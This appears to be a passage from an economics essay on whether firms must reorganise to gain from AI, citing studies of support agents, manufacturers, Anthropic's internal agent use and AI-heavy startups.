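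The support agents in Brynjolfsson's study gained from an AI assistant added to their existing job, so it is hard to defend the claim that companies gain nothing until they reorganise. A more modest claim is that reorganising matters where work passes between many people. That fits the code review queues at many software teams, but it doesn't explain the small gain at Alibaba, where agents, like those in Brynjolfsson's study, handle their own chats.

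### Will better agents need less redesign?

Companies had to rebuild their factories around electric motors because motors couldn't adapt to the existing layouts. An AI agent might eventually adapt to a company as easily as a new employee does. If it can phone building sites, understand the foreman and write the report in the client's preferred format, a construction company doesn't need to change its forms or buy a new system.

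Anthropic's staff have had unusually good agents, and their work has changed a great deal. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new tools. Booming demand for Claude may explain some of the extra sales, but it would explain the increases in contracts and code less easily.

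The bottleneck at Anthropic is now people's attention. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Employees have responded to the volume of agent output by building tools to keep track of the agents, which is a kind of reorganisation.

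So better agents have changed what Anthropic needs to reorganise, but it still needs to reorganise. That could change again if people came to trust agents enough to stop reading most of their work. Many people probably already trust them that much to summarise a meeting. But someone has to be responsible for the result of a loan or a legal contract. Deciding who that is and what they must check is part of organising a company's work, and the company still has to do it even if a better model makes the checking easier to skip.

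### Could new companies replace the old ones?

Established companies may never reorganise successfully and may lose their customers to new ones. A startup can arrange its work around AI from the start and has no older system to keep running alongside it. McElheran and colleagues found that younger manufacturers coped better with AI than older ones, especially startups that were trying to grow.

Some of the startups that Anthropic interviewed operate very differently from ordinary companies. At one, the chief operating officer said that 90 percent of the operating budget went on AI tokens and 10 percent on people. Six startups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees. If that is accurate, AI has quadrupled their output per worker. But they were guessing, because they have never operated without AI, and if they spend heavily on tokens, their output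 per dollar may have risen much less.

Established companies have advantages such as customers, licences and decades of records. Large ones can also apply what they learn at one site to others. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories without AI were 40 percent more productive if they belonged to a firm that used AI elsewhere. The size of this estimate calls for the same caution as the 44 percent loss, which comes from the same technique, but it suggests that a big company can learn from AI at one factory without disrupting the others.

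If new companies do take over, the redesign view would still be right about why AI pays off, because those companies would have organised their work around it. The gains would then go mostly to them, however, and not to Kutcher's clients.
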